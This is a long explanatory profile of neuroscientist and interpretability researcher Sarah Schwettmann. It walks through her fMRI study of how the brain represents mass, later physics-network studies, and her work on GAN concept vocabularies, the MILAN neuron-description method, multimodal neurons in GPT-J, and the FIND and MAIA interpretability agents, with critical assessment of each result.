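# Sarah Schwettmann: from brain science at MIT to co-founding Transluce

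## Her career in outline and her doctoral research on the brain

Sarah Schwettmann is a neuroscientist turned machine-learning researcher who co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for understanding AI systems. She did her doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she published her main study of the human brain in 2019 and defended her thesis in 2021. She then studied artificial neural networks at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Rising Stars in EECS, an academic careers programme, listed her as a postdoctoral research scientist there in 2024 (*Sarah Schwettmann*). Transluce launched in October 2024, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's profile of her co-founder, *Jacob Steinhardt*. Her mentor page at MATS, an AI safety training programme, lists her as Transluce's chief scientist (*Sarah Schwettmann*).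 She has also taught an MIT course called Vision in Art and Neuroscience, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Sarah Schwettmann*.

Most of her research is about representations, which are patterns of activity, in a brain or an artificial network, that carry information about something, such as an object's mass. An artificial network consists of simple elements, called neurons or units, each of which outputs a number (its activation) for every input. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside such a network and why it behaves as it does. Interpretability researchers can usually read every activation exactly, while a neuroscientist studying a human volunteer has much less data.

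Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the activity of nerve cells by several seconds. The scanner returns one value at a time for each small block of tissue, or voxel, and a voxel a few millimetres wide holds many thousands of cells. A single voxel is unlikely to show that someone is looking at a heavy object, but a pattern across hundreds of voxels may. Researchers usually test for this by decoding. They label each recorded pattern with what the person was seeing, train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) on some of the patterns, and test it on the rest. With two equally frequent categories, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.50, so a classifier that reliably does better shows that the patterns carry information about the difference. If it still does better when the test scenes differ from the training scenes in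 other respects, the representation is invariant to those differences.

Schwettmann did her doctorate in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences as a National Science Foundation (NSF) Fellow. Her advisers were Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist who builds computational models of human reasoning, and Antonio Torralba, who works on computer vision. The department scheduled her defence for 30 August 2021. Her thesis, *Generalizable Representations for Vision in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, starts from an idea called inverse graphics. A graphics program turns a description of a scene into an image. Inverse graphics is the idea that the brain works back from the image to the description by inverting a generative model, which produces data such as images from a set of underlying variables. She argued that researchers can test this idea by looking in the brain for the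 variables the model would need. She did this for physical reasoning, then turned to artificial vision networks in the second half of the thesis.

### Simulation or pattern recognition

Most adults can see that a stack of plates is about to topple without working out the mechanics. Psychologists call this everyday understanding intuitive physics, and they disagree about how people manage it. On one account, the mind runs something like the physics engine of a video game, which predicts what will happen from a description of the objects in the scene, including their sizes and masses, and a model of the forces acting on them. On the rival account, people don't use masses and forces. They have watched many things fall and collide, and they recognise patterns that tend to precede particular outcomes, much as a deep neural network can learn to label pictures of block towers as stable or unstable.

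Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and the MIT neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher tested the two accounts in *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, published in *eLife* in 2019. If the brain regions that people use for physical reasoning only recognise patterns, they should hold low-level visual features, or at best information about mass tied to one kind of situation, such as the size of a splash. If they serve a physics engine, they should hold mass in the same form whether the object splashes, slides or falls, because the engine needs the same quantity every time. Finding mass information within a single scenario would therefore not distinguish between the accounts. The team chose mass because every object has it and because, by Newton's second law, it governs how anything moves under a force.

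To find the relevant brain regions, the team first had each participant watch films of unstable block towers and answer one of two questions about them: would more blocks land on the red or the green side of the floor, or did the tower contain more blue or more yellow blocks? The team kept the voxels that responded more strongly during the first question, within five areas of the frontal and parietal lobes that earlier work had linked more to physical than to social events. Later papers call these areas the physics network. Schwettmann did the formal analysis, and all three authors are credited with the conception. She had presented an early version of the finding at a conference the year before, in *Evidence for an Intuitive Physics Engine in the Human Brain* (Schwettmann, Fischer and colleagues, 2018).

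### The three experiments

In the first experiment, six people watched three-second films of a cone, a half-sphere or a rectangular block as it splashed into water, dropped onto a pillow or sat in the stream of a hairdryer. Each shape came in two versions that looked the same, one empty (45 g) and one filled with lead pellets and flour (90 g), so participants could judge the mass only from how the object behaved. After each film they pressed a button for "light" or "heavy", and 88% of their answers were right. The team trained the classifier on two scenarios and tested it on the third, with a mean accuracy of 0.64.

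The experiment's design ruled out several simpler explanations. Light and heavy objects came in the same shapes and colours, so the classifier could not have used those to tell them apart. It could not have relied on the amount of movement either, because heavy objects caused more movement in the water and on the pillow, but only the light ones moved in front of the hairdryer. The team also swapped the meaning of the two buttons halfway through, so the patterns could not reflect a plan to move a particular finger.

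But a participant who has just decided "heavy" may hold that answer in mind whichever finger will report it, and the classifier might have picked up the answer instead of the mass. To test this, the second experiment showed six new people the same films and had them judge mass in some blocks and colour (red or orange) in others, in alternation. The classifier decoded mass with an accuracy of 0.63 when they judged mass and 0.61 when they judged colour, so the mass information was present even when the task didn't require it. The classifier also failed to decode colour from the same voxels while people were judging colour, which it should have been able to do if these regions merely stored whatever answer a person was about to give.

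People who had just spent a block judging mass might have kept thinking about it during the colour block, so in the third experiment the team never mentioned mass. Twenty people watched objects slide down a ramp towards half a ping-pong ball and predicted whether the collision would knock the ball past a line. The objects were made of aluminium, cardboard, lego or cork. The aluminium and cardboard objects were light and the lego and cork ones heavy, while aluminium and lego slid easily and cardboard and cork did not. The team could therefore train the classifier to tell light from heavy on aluminium and lego, for example, and then test it on cardboard and cork. It scored 0.60 on such tests.

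The published measurements of movement suggest that this design was a good one. Lego produced the most motion on screen, followed by aluminium, cardboard and cork. A classifier that had learned from the slippery pair that more motion means heavier would have labelled both of the other materials light and scored at chance. The team also tracked the eyes of six participants and found no significant difference in gaze between heavy and light objects.

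### How much the result supports

With an accuracy of 0.60, the classifier was wrong four times in ten. Scanner noise lowers any such score, so a weak score need not mean a weak representation, but the statistics are not strong either. Three of the four main tests gave p-values between 0.03 and 0.04, against a threshold of 0.05, and the fourth, mass decoding during the colour task, gave 0.003. The team did not correct for multiple comparisons; the team reasoned that each participant supplied independent data. The groups of six were small, and the power analysis used to choose their size assumed the largest possible effect, a success rate of 1 against 0.5 by chance.

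The consistency across people is much better evidence. Decoding accuracy was above 0.50 in 31 of the 32 participants. If each person's result had been a coin toss, 31 or more heads would come up about once in 130 million tries. There is little doubt, then, that these regions carry some information about mass, but how much is less clear. The test statistic for the third experiment implies that accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.20, twice the average gain over chance. Since nearly everyone scored above 0.50, a few people probably account for much of that average gain.

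The weakest part of the paper is a negative result. In six of the people who did the ramp task, the team also searched the ventral visual pathway, which runs along the lower side of the brain and supports object recognition. They found no significant invariant decoding of mass there (p = 0.39 in one area and 0.67 in another). Other researchers had reported in 2014 that activity in these areas predicts the weight of an object a person is about to lift. Schwettmann and colleagues suggested that the ventral areas may represent weight only when someone is planning an action. They may be right, but a null result in six people is weak evidence for this explanation.

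In *How the brain represents mass*, a commentary in *eLife*, Fairchild and Snow (2020) accepted the finding and extended the point about location. They proposed that the brain may first work out weight in the dorsal (upper, fronto-parietal) regions, and that ventral areas may receive the signal later, during action planning. Jacqueline Snow and co-workers had studied a patient who could still judge weight after damage to the ventral visual cortex on both sides, which shows that people can judge weight without those areas. But the case doesn't show which region comes first in a healthy brain, and a scanner that takes one picture every two seconds is poorly suited to measuring that order.

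Even if the frontal and parietal regions hold mass in an invariant form, it does not follow that they simulate anything. Decoding shows that information is present in a form that a simple classifier can read, but not that the brain uses it, or what for. A physics engine needs mass as an input, so the experiments could have counted against the simulation account, and they did not. But a system that plans how hard to grip an object needs mass as well. A pattern recogniser with broad enough experience might also represent mass in general terms because that is an efficient way to sort what it has seen. The argument for simulation therefore depends on how surprising an invariant representation of mass would be if the rival account were true. Schwettmann and her co-authors thought it would be surprising, since among the computational models of the day those with an explicit physics engine generalised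 best. That is reasonable, but it rests partly on the state of modelling in 2019. They were suitably careful to conclude only that the regions hold the type of representation that would serve as the input to an engine.

The mass experiments did not address whether the brain keeps updating the state of objects over short intervals, as a simulation must. *Dynamic tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex*, a monkey study from January 2025, treats this as the key question about the engine.

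### What later studies added

Schwettmann moved on to artificial networks and is not an author of the studies that followed. Kanwisher and Tenenbaum continued the work, largely with the MIT researcher R. T. Pramod. In *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain*, Pramod, Cohen and colleagues (2022) applied the same logic to stability. Thirteen people looked at photographs of objects and people in stable or precarious positions, and of people near dangerous or harmless animals. In the physics network, the patterns that separated stable from unstable objects also separated stable from unstable people, but did not separate the dangerous from the harmless animal scenes, so danger or excitement alone does not explain them. Patterns in ventral cortex did not generalize from objects to people, and this time the team tested the difference between the regions directly and found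 it significant (p = 0.027). They also tested an artificial network for image recognition. Its features distinguished stable from unstable with 60 to 75% accuracy within each kind of picture, but accuracy fell to near chance across kinds.

Pramod and colleagues also found that the physics network responded more strongly to unstable scenes, where there is more to simulate. They called this preliminary evidence for simulation, "albeit not definitive". They left open whether a network trained extensively on stability itself would generalise, so the comparison counts against only one sort of pattern recognition. They also acknowledged that the physics regions overlap with the "multiple demand" system, a set of areas that become active in almost any hard task.

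That last worry is now weaker. In *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*, Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025) mapped both systems in the same 20 people and found an overlap of 0.08, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (identical). But a distinct network may still not be a general-purpose engine. Fischer and Mahon (2022) proposed that it has a narrower role, predicting how a person's own actions will change the world and how physical events will constrain those actions. Information about mass would be as useful for those predictions as for a general-purpose engine.

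The 2019 films showed only rigid objects. For *Dissociable cortical regions represent things and stuff in the human brain* (2025), Paulun, Pramod and colleagues showed 28 people animations of rigid and soft objects, liquids and grains. The physics network responded to all four, but more to objects than to liquids and grains, while a neighbouring patch of cortex showed the reverse pattern. Kanwisher had expected a complication like this. "It's not going to be like one hyper-specific region," she said in the McGovern Institute's *Illuminating the architecture of the mind* (2024). Game developers tend to simulate solids and fluids with different engines, and Paulun and colleagues took the division in cortex as a sign that the brain does something similar. However, they mainly measured the strength of the response, which does not show whether the regions represent a property such as viscosity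 in the way they appear to represent mass.

The negative result in the ventral pathway now looks less secure. At the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Intuitive physical reasoning in brains, minds, and machines* (2026), the neuroscientist SP Arun reported recordings from freely moving monkeys. After the monkeys had handled objects, neurons in their inferior temporal cortex, a high-level part of the ventral pathway, began to encode the objects' mass. The people in Schwettmann's ramp experiment had also handled the objects, for five seconds each, before they entered the scanner. The results may differ because monkeys and humans differ, or because fMRI in six people missed signals that electrodes can detect.

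Researchers have now recorded from the human physics network with electrodes too. *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Bougou, Pramod and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings from two men with paralysis who had implants in the superior parietal lobule, which lies within one of the areas Schwettmann had searched. One of the men watched animations in which a cylinder rolled towards a bowl or a cube flew towards a mug, and either hit it or missed. His neurons fired more before a hit than before a miss, starting about 400 milliseconds before contact. A decoder trained to tell hits from misses with rolling objects could also predict the outcome for thrown ones before contact, but only when it used cells that had responded preferentially to physical events in other tasks. The same population carried information about which hand movement the man intended. This fits Fischer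 and Mahon's proposal about as well as it fits the idea of a general engine.

This activity comes closer to simulation than mass decoding did, because it concerns something that has not happened yet. But a learned sense of where a moving object is heading might produce the same signal, and the single-cell results come from one person. Bougou and colleagues did not test whether these cells encode mass, and they leave open whether the circuit computes its predictions step by step.

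## From brains to artificial networks

Schwettmann explained her move to artificial networks in her thesis. She had been able to look for mass in the brain because existing physics engines need it as an input. No known model does the same for the style or mood of a scene, taking "festive" as an input and producing a picture of a festive street, so it is unclear what the brain would have to invert to see that a street is festive. Schwettmann proposed studying such concepts in large generative models that learn the structure of images entirely from data. If one of these models can make the same street look more or less festive, something in its latent space (the internal variables from which it makes its output) must control the difference, and researchers can search for it.

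This is a good reason to study image generators, but what a generator has learned may not match what the brain does. In the experiments that followed, people looked at generated images but nobody recorded their brain activity, so the results concern which changes inside a generator people can recognise and name.

Schwettmann also explored how people experience images in an MIT course called Vision in Art and Neuroscience. She taught it with the neuroscientist Pawan Sinha and the light artist Seth Riskin, to about twenty students a year according to the Dana Center's *In Conversation*. Students learn about a stage of visual processing in a seminar and then use light to experiment with it in a studio. In one exercise, they look into a uniformly lit field with no structure and notice their minds trying to interpret it. In Arts at MIT's *3 Questions* (2019), Schwettmann said that "perception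 is a fundamentally creative act", because the brain builds a rich world from limited and noisy data. She saw her research on mental models of physics as part of the same question.

In her thesis, Schwettmann also objected that earlier interpretability researchers usually drew up a list of concepts and then checked which parts of a network matched them, so they could not discover a concept they hadn't listed. David Bau, another of Torralba's doctoral students, had led some of the best-known work of this kind. His Network Dissection (2017) labelled a neuron by comparing the image regions that activated it with regions that already had labels such as "tree". Both of Schwettmann's advisers were among his co-authors on GAN Dissection (2019), a study of image generators. Bau then worked with Schwettmann on methods that didn't use a fixed list.

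### A vocabulary for an image generator

In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) let people supply the concepts. They used a version of BigGAN trained on pictures of 365 kinds of scene. BigGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to make images by competing with a second network that tries to tell them from real ones. It turns a scene type and a list of numbers, called the latent vector, into an image. Adding another vector, called a direction, to the latent vector changes the image. For example, earlier researchers had found a direction in a different generator that turns on the lights in most images of bedrooms.

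A random direction tends to alter many things at once, so the team searched for directions that changed a chosen layer of the generator as little as possible. Later layers control finer details, so holding one layer nearly constant limits what can change in the picture. For each layer, the team took random directions of length 1 and adjusted them to minimise the squared difference between the layer's output with and without the added direction. They started at the last layer and worked backwards, keeping each new direction at right angles to those found for later layers so that the set would cover different kinds of change.

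The team found 20 directions for each of 64 starting vectors, or 1,280 directions. They applied each one to images of a cottage, a kitchen, a lake and a medina (an outdoor market), and paid online workers six cents to describe how the image had changed. One worker wrote that snow had appeared, that the sky was now "electric blue with eerie dark clouds" and that the scene looked colder. The 5,120 descriptions contained 2,800 distinct concepts, 1,372 of which appeared more than once. In a separate comparison, people used a wider vocabulary to describe these directions than random ones (3,156 distinct words against 2,316), but agreed with each other only slightly more about what they saw.

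Since most descriptions mentioned several changes, the team still had to work out which part of a direction belonged to which word. They assumed that directions add up, so that the direction for "tall red building" is roughly the sum of those for "tall", "red" and "building". Let D be a table of the directions people described, with one direction per row, and let W record which words each description contains (1 for present, 0 for absent). The unknown word directions are the rows of a third table, V. The team chose V to minimise

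‖WV − D‖² + 100‖V‖²

The first term is small when the word directions add up to the ones people described. The second keeps the word directions short, so that the direction for a rare word cannot fit every quirk of the one or two images it described. If "snow" appears in many descriptions alongside different words, whatever the described directions have in common ends up in the row for "snow". The team acknowledged that addition is an approximation, since "red" means one colour in hair and another in brick.

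To test the vocabulary, the team showed people an image and four altered versions of it, and asked which alteration matched a given word. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. People were right 66% of the time when the image was new but showed the type of scene from which the team had learned the word's direction, and 39% of the time when it showed a different type. The paper's text wrongly calls 39% a majority, though it is well above chance. Some failures were to be expected because some changes don't suit every scene, such as adding kitchen appliances to a lake.

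The team also averaged pairs of directions, such as "mountain" and "dark", and asked people to find the image that contained both concepts. Participants were right 44% of the time, and the team concluded that the concepts combine reliably. But of the three wrong images, one contained only the first concept, one only the second, and one neither. Someone who could see only the darkness would therefore have two images to choose between and would score 50% by guessing. The result shows only that people often saw at least one of the two concepts.

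Among the 20 most frequent concepts for each scene, people recognised attributes 79% of the time, objects 64% and geometry (such as "angle" or "larger") 47%. All but one of those attributes described colour or light, which are much easier to define than mood. The strongest evidence is for words like "blue" and "darker", rather than the words that had motivated the project, such as "festive", the paper's opening example.

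### Describing single neurons

The group next turned from directions to individual neurons. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduced MILAN, short for mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons. MILAN describes each neuron in a vision network with a phrase, such as "the top boundaries of horizontal objects".

MILAN starts from a neuron's exemplars, the inputs that activate it most strongly. The team took 15 images per neuron and masked everything except the regions where the activation was in its top 1%. They did this for about 20,000 neurons in seven networks, showed each set to three online workers and asked what the regions had in common. They trained two models on the resulting 60,000 descriptions, one to estimate p(d|E), the probability that a person would give the description d for the exemplars E,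 and one to estimate p(d), the probability of that description regardless of the neuron.

The likeliest description is often too vague to be useful. Evan Hernandez, the paper's lead author, pointed out in MIT News' *Demystifying machine-learning systems* that "dog" might be accurate for many neurons in an image classifier without saying what distinguishes them. MILAN therefore looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information with the exemplars:

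log p(d|E) − log p(d)

For example, suppose people would describe a neuron's exemplars as "animal" with probability 0.30 and as "top of a dog's head" with probability 0.05. Across all neurons, they use these descriptions with probabilities 0.20 and 0.002. "Animal" scores log(0.30/0.20), or 0.41 in natural logarithms, because people use it for so many neurons. "Top of a dog's head" scores much higher, at log(0.05/0.002), or 3.22.

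In practice this formula produced awkward phrases, because it penalises common words such as "the". The team therefore multiplied the second term by 0.2 and applied the new formula only to 50 candidates that were already likely given the exemplars. With that weight, the ranking in the invented example reverses, with "animal" scoring −0.88 and "top of a dog's head" −1.75. The specific phrase would score −0.65, and so rank first, if its probability given the exemplars were 0.15 instead of 0.05. The working version of MILAN thus favours specific descriptions much less strongly than the original formula, and selects them only when they are fairly likely given the exemplars.

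The team tested MILAN on networks left out of its training, and compared its descriptions with people's using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. On four image classifiers, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, against 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Most of this advantage came from the human annotations. A version that chose the most likely description scored 0.27 to 0.34, and on one of the four networks the mutual information term added only 0.01. *DeViL* (2023) describes a later method that also learned from these annotations and scored 0.382 on average, against MILAN's 0.362. *CoSy* (2024) notes that dependence on this dataset limits MILAN on other tasks. MILAN's descriptions could also be badly wrong when the concepts were unfamiliar. For example, it labelled one neuron that responded to brass instruments "noodle dishes".

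A high score shows only that MILAN describes the exemplars much as people do, and people can be wrong about the neuron too. If a neuron responds strongly to dogs and moderately to wheels, its top 15 images may all show dogs, and neither MILAN nor a human annotator will mention wheels. A description of what activates a neuron also doesn't reveal what the network does with the neuron's output. Researchers have to intervene to learn that, for instance by switching the neuron off. When Hernandez and colleagues did this in one classifier, accuracy fell unusually fast as they removed neurons whose descriptions contained many adjectives, and unusually slowly as they removed neurons whose descriptions joined very different things, such as "dog faces and cupcakes".

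### Auditing and editing

The team also used MILAN to audit networks for sensitivity to faces. Other researchers had trained 12 image classifiers on pictures with blurred faces, to protect people's privacy. The team searched MILAN's descriptions for words such as "face" and "nose" and inspected the matching neurons by hand. They found 142 that were selective for unblurred human faces, a few of which seemed to prefer female or Asian faces. Classifiers trained on ordinary pictures had 213, so blurring had reduced this sensitivity by about a third without removing it. The true numbers may be higher, since the search would miss any face neuron that MILAN had described in other terms. The team did not test whether the classifiers used these neurons to make decisions.

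The editing experiment included such a test. The team trained a classifier on ten kinds of object and printed the correct name in the corner of half the training images, so that it could learn to rely on the text. They then tested it on images with randomly chosen names, most of them wrong. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without misleading text. MILAN identified 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined as related to text, and removing just 13 of them raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. When the team chose neurons without using MILAN's descriptions, the gain was less than one point, so the descriptions helped. But the team had used the misleading images to decide how many neurons to remove. When they chose the number without those images, the gain was 3.1 points, a little over a quarter of the 11.1 points lost to the misleading text.

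Hernandez led the work on MILAN, with Schwettmann as second author and Jacob Andreas, an MIT computer scientist, as senior author. Andreas also advised Hernandez on a master's thesis of the same title, and Schwettmann covered the method in her own thesis. Schwettmann was first author of the vocabulary paper and Hernandez was second. Bau, Torralba and Andreas co-authored both papers. MILAN collected exemplars using a method from Network Dissection, which Bau and Torralba had developed with others. Schwettmann told MIT News that MILAN was "an approach to interpretability that starts from the bottom up", the kind of approach her thesis had called for.

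### From images to language models

Schwettmann's next study of neurons began with a question William Molyneux asked John Locke in 1688, which was whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch. In 2011 researchers including Sinha, who taught with Schwettmann, found that newly sighted people could not do so immediately but learned within days. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023), Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues studied a similar situation in a machine. Other researchers had used a single linear layer to connect GPT-J, a language model trained only on text, to BEIT, a network trained only on images. The combination could write captions.

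If that layer translated images into words, its output should resemble words that fit the image. The team found that the words nearest to its output matched the images no better than the words nearest to random vectors, which suggests that the translation happened inside the language model. To find the neurons responsible, the team estimated how much a caption word depends on each neuron by multiplying the neuron's output by the sensitivity of the word's score to that output. They then ran the neuron's outgoing weights through the model's final word-prediction step to see which words it promotes. On the project page, Schwettmann and colleagues show one neuron that responds most to water in images and promotes "swim", "fishes" and "Aqua".

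Removing the 6,400 highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of those in the relevant layers of GPT-J, cut the probability of the caption word by 80% on average. Removing the same number of random neurons from those layers had little effect. Some drop was to be expected, because the team had selected neurons for their estimated effect on that word, but the experiment confirms that the estimates were useful. Unlike MILAN, this method accounts for what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. However, only half of the high-scoring neurons promoted mostly recognisable words, and the team studied a single combined model. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) describes a later search for such neurons.

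Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single phrase rarely fits them, and by 2026 researchers often described other parts of a model's computation instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the current methods. One is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set, in the hope that each feature has one meaning. By mid-2024 researchers could extract features this way from models with billions of parameters. But some features never activate, and others change when researchers repeat the training. Another approach is to fine-tune a language model to describe activations in words, which makes a separate captioning system like MILAN's unnecessary. The survey also covers agents that investigate other models, the approach Schwettmann took up in 2023.

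## AI agents that run experiments on other networks

MILAN describes a neuron from a fixed set of images, so it cannot check its own descriptions. If all 15 images show dogs on grass, it cannot try an image of a dog on sand to test whether the grass matters. An interpretability agent can run such tests. It is an AI system that forms hypotheses about another system, tests them by experiment and reports an explanation, using each result to choose the next experiment. Schwettmann published her first work on such agents in 2023 with Tamar Rott Shaham, a postdoctoral researcher at CSAIL. They are joint first authors of the group's two main papers on the approach, which introduced FIND and MAIA.

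### Functions with known answers

It is hard to tell whether an agent has explained a neuron in a trained network correctly, because nobody knows the right answer in advance. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) instead tests agents on more than 2,000 functions that the researchers wrote themselves, asking them to work out what each one does. A thousand take numbers and compute something like a straight line or a sine wave. Another thousand change strings of letters, for instance by reversing a word and then replacing one of its letters. The rest take words. Some score how closely a word is associated with a concept, such as plants, or with either of two concepts, since real neurons often respond to several things. Others look up facts, such as the capital of a country.

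The team also built irregularities into some functions. A numeric function might return random values over a short interval, and the function for capitals might return "undefined" for every country in Asia. An agent that tries only a few typical inputs will miss these, and it could miss a bias in a real network in the same way.

To make the concept functions, the team told a language model, Vicuna-13B, to answer 1 if a word was associated with the concept and 0 if it was not. Each function outputs p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities Vicuna assigns to answers 1 and 0. Outputs averaged 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for words they had linked to other concepts, so the functions match their concepts well but not perfectly.

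The agent treats each function as a black box: it can choose inputs and read outputs but cannot see the code. In one run, an agent built on GPT-4 started with six common words, and only "car" scored high (0.98). It then tried six more, including "bicycle" (0.41) and "airplane" (0.001), and guessed that the concept was related to transport. "Bus" scored 0.98, "train" 0.13 and "boat" almost nothing, which suggested ground transport. The results of a last round with motorcycles, helicopters and submarines fitted that idea. The agent's final answer was ground transportation vehicles, but the correct answer was road transport. The agent did not follow up the low score for "train", which was a clue to the difference.

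For numbers and strings, the agent must also write code that does the same thing as the function. If f is the true function and g is the agent's version, numeric code passes when

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²] < 0.1

for x between −128 and 128. In other words, its average squared error must be less than a tenth of the average squared value of f. For strings, only an exact match with the right output counts. The team scores descriptions in words differently: a second language model reads the description and picks which of three examples it fits, so guessing would score 0.33.

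GPT-4 was the best of the four models in the study, but its agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. The code it wrote passed for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions. Its descriptions of string functions scored 0.82, but on an easier test, in which a vague description can be enough to pick out the right example.

Some failures occurred even though the agent had run enough experiments. One numeric function stays near 9.7, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and then stays near 0.7. The agent measured it at every whole number from −50 to 50, and got 8.05 at x = 5 and 1.23 at x = 7. It then reported that the drop lay between −6 and 0, although it had measured 9.7 at 0.

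To find out how much the experiments helped, the team compared the agent with GPT-4 working from supplied examples, as MILAN does. GPT-4 received ten inputs with their outputs, two of them related to the function, and could not try any others.

| What GPT-4 had to work with | Score on concepts | Score on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ten examples, no experiments | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Experiments, no examples | 0.56 | 0.78 |
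| Ten examples and experiments | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Schwettmann and colleagues' claim that their agents outperformed non-interactive methods is not true for concepts. Without examples, the agent did much worse, because it tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and often never tried anything close to a narrow concept such as arachnids. When it had examples, also running experiments did not improve its score on concepts, though it helped a good deal with facts. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the agent, since the examples were written by people who knew the answers. The team concluded that agents would need better tools, including one for finding good starting examples. Much stronger language models now exist, so the 48% does not show how well a current agent would do.

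### How MAIA studies a neuron

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues gave such tools to an agent called MAIA and applied it to real vision networks. They built MAIA on GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images as well as text. Andreas and Torralba were again co-authors.

A user asks MAIA a question in ordinary language, such as which visual concepts activate a particular neuron. MAIA often starts by retrieving the neuron's exemplars from a large collection of photographs. It lists several hypotheses about what they have in common and writes a short Python program to test them. The program can generate new images from a text prompt, edit them (such as replacing a dog with a cat) and feed them to the network. For each image, MAIA gets back the neuron's activation and a copy with the most active region highlighted. It then revises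 its hypotheses, writes another program and repeats this process until it is confident enough to give a description and a short label.

*MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, from MIT CSAIL, describes a neuron whose exemplars showed people in formal clothes and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA first guessed that the neuron responded to facial expressions, chins or neckties. All three tend to appear together in photographs of people in suits, so more of those photographs would not have shown which guess was right. MAIA instead edited a picture of a face to add a bow tie, and the activation rose, which only the necktie guess explains. It also generated pictures of bow ties on a pet and on a child, which tests whether the wearer matters.

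Schwettmann told MIT CSAIL that "a key advantage of a system like MAIA is its flexibility". MAIA can design new experiments for new questions, while MILAN could only describe neurons.

### Comparison with MILAN and human experts

The team had MAIA and MILAN describe 100 neurons in each of three vision networks, ResNet-152, DINO and CLIP. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of these neurons using MAIA's tools. GPT-4 used the descriptions to write prompts for images that should activate each neuron and neutral images that should not, and the team measured the activations. Images that matched MAIA's descriptions activated the neurons more than images that matched MILAN's in all three networks (3.50 against 2.99 in ResNet-152, for example). MAIA did about as well as the experts in DINO and CLIP, but worse in ResNet-152, where the experts' descriptions scored 4.15.

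The paper's appendix includes a comparison less favorable to MAIA, with CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method that labels neurons without designing experiments. In ResNet-152 and CLIP, the gap in activation between matching and neutral images was slightly larger for CLIP-Dissect (2.23 and 1.81) than for MAIA (2.17 and 1.66). In DINO, MAIA was far ahead on matching images, at 1.93 against 0.44. In two of the three networks, MAIA's experiments gave it no clear advantage over the best method that didn't use them.

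In another test, people read a description and chose which of four sets of images would strongly activate the neuron. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Depending on the network, people chose correctly 48 to 66% of the time with MILAN's descriptions, 65 to 79% with MAIA's and 70 to 85% with the experts'. This test is better evidence because it measures whether people can use a description to predict what activates the neuron. It supports the claim that MAIA improves on MILAN, but the experts' descriptions did better than MAIA's in every network, by 14 percentage points in DINO.

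The team also made 85 synthetic neurons, using software that finds whatever object a text prompt names. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two, and some to a concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who saw the true labels preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time. On the quarter of these neurons that the experts had described, the judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' 53% of the time. But the software can only find things that are easy to name, so the test leaves out the neurons that a description in words is most likely to get wrong. Rott Shaham and colleagues pointed out that the software cannot imitate neurons that detect edges, or ones that respond to a spoke pattern found in both flower petals and bicycle wheels.

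### Finding faults in classifiers

MAIA helped improve a classifier that had learned to rely on image backgrounds. The team trained a network to recognise four breeds of dog in images where each breed usually appeared against a particular kind of background, such as snow or jungle. Its accuracy was 73.1% on test images with different pairings. The team picked the 50 most informative neurons in the last layer and had MAIA test whether each one responded to a single breed whatever the background. MAIA kept 22. A simple classifier that used only those 22 neurons scored 83.7%, compared with 77.9% for all 50 and 75.7% for 22 chosen by a standard statistical method. Using MILAN's captions to choose neurons gave 78.6%.

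This test measures whether MAIA's choices improve accuracy, so it does not depend on anyone's opinion of MAIA's explanations. The statistical method did better than MAIA, at 86.5%, when it had data in which breed and background were unrelated, but such data is often unavailable. MAIA's instructions helped it by listing the possible backgrounds and explaining what an unreliable neuron would look like, though they did not say which breed went with which background. An earlier version of MAIA's image generator had also produced the dataset, so MAIA's test images were probably closer than usual to the classifier's training images.

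The team also used MAIA to look for biases in an ImageNet classifier, and it found that the classifier was likely to misclassify black labradors. This was only a demonstration, with examples for a selection of classes and no estimate of how many of the reported biases were real or how many MAIA had missed.

Rott Shaham told MIT CSAIL that the goal was to "create an AI researcher that can conduct interpretability experiments autonomously". Jacob Steinhardt, who was not involved in the research but later co-founded Transluce with Schwettmann, said that scaling up such methods could be one of the most important ways to oversee AI safely.

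### Can the explanations be trusted?

Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA sometimes designed experiments that favoured its first guess. In one case it generated an underwater scene that activated a neuron more strongly than any of the exemplars, then gave a description of the neuron specific to that scene without testing anything else. The team had tried to limit such errors by letting MAIA ask a new instance of GPT-4V, one that had not been given its hypotheses, to describe the images.

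MAIA's instructions may have made the problem worse. They told it to update its hypotheses only when activations were higher than in previous experiments. An agent that followed this literally would ignore an image that should have activated the neuron but didn't, even though such an image is the best evidence that a hypothesis is wrong.

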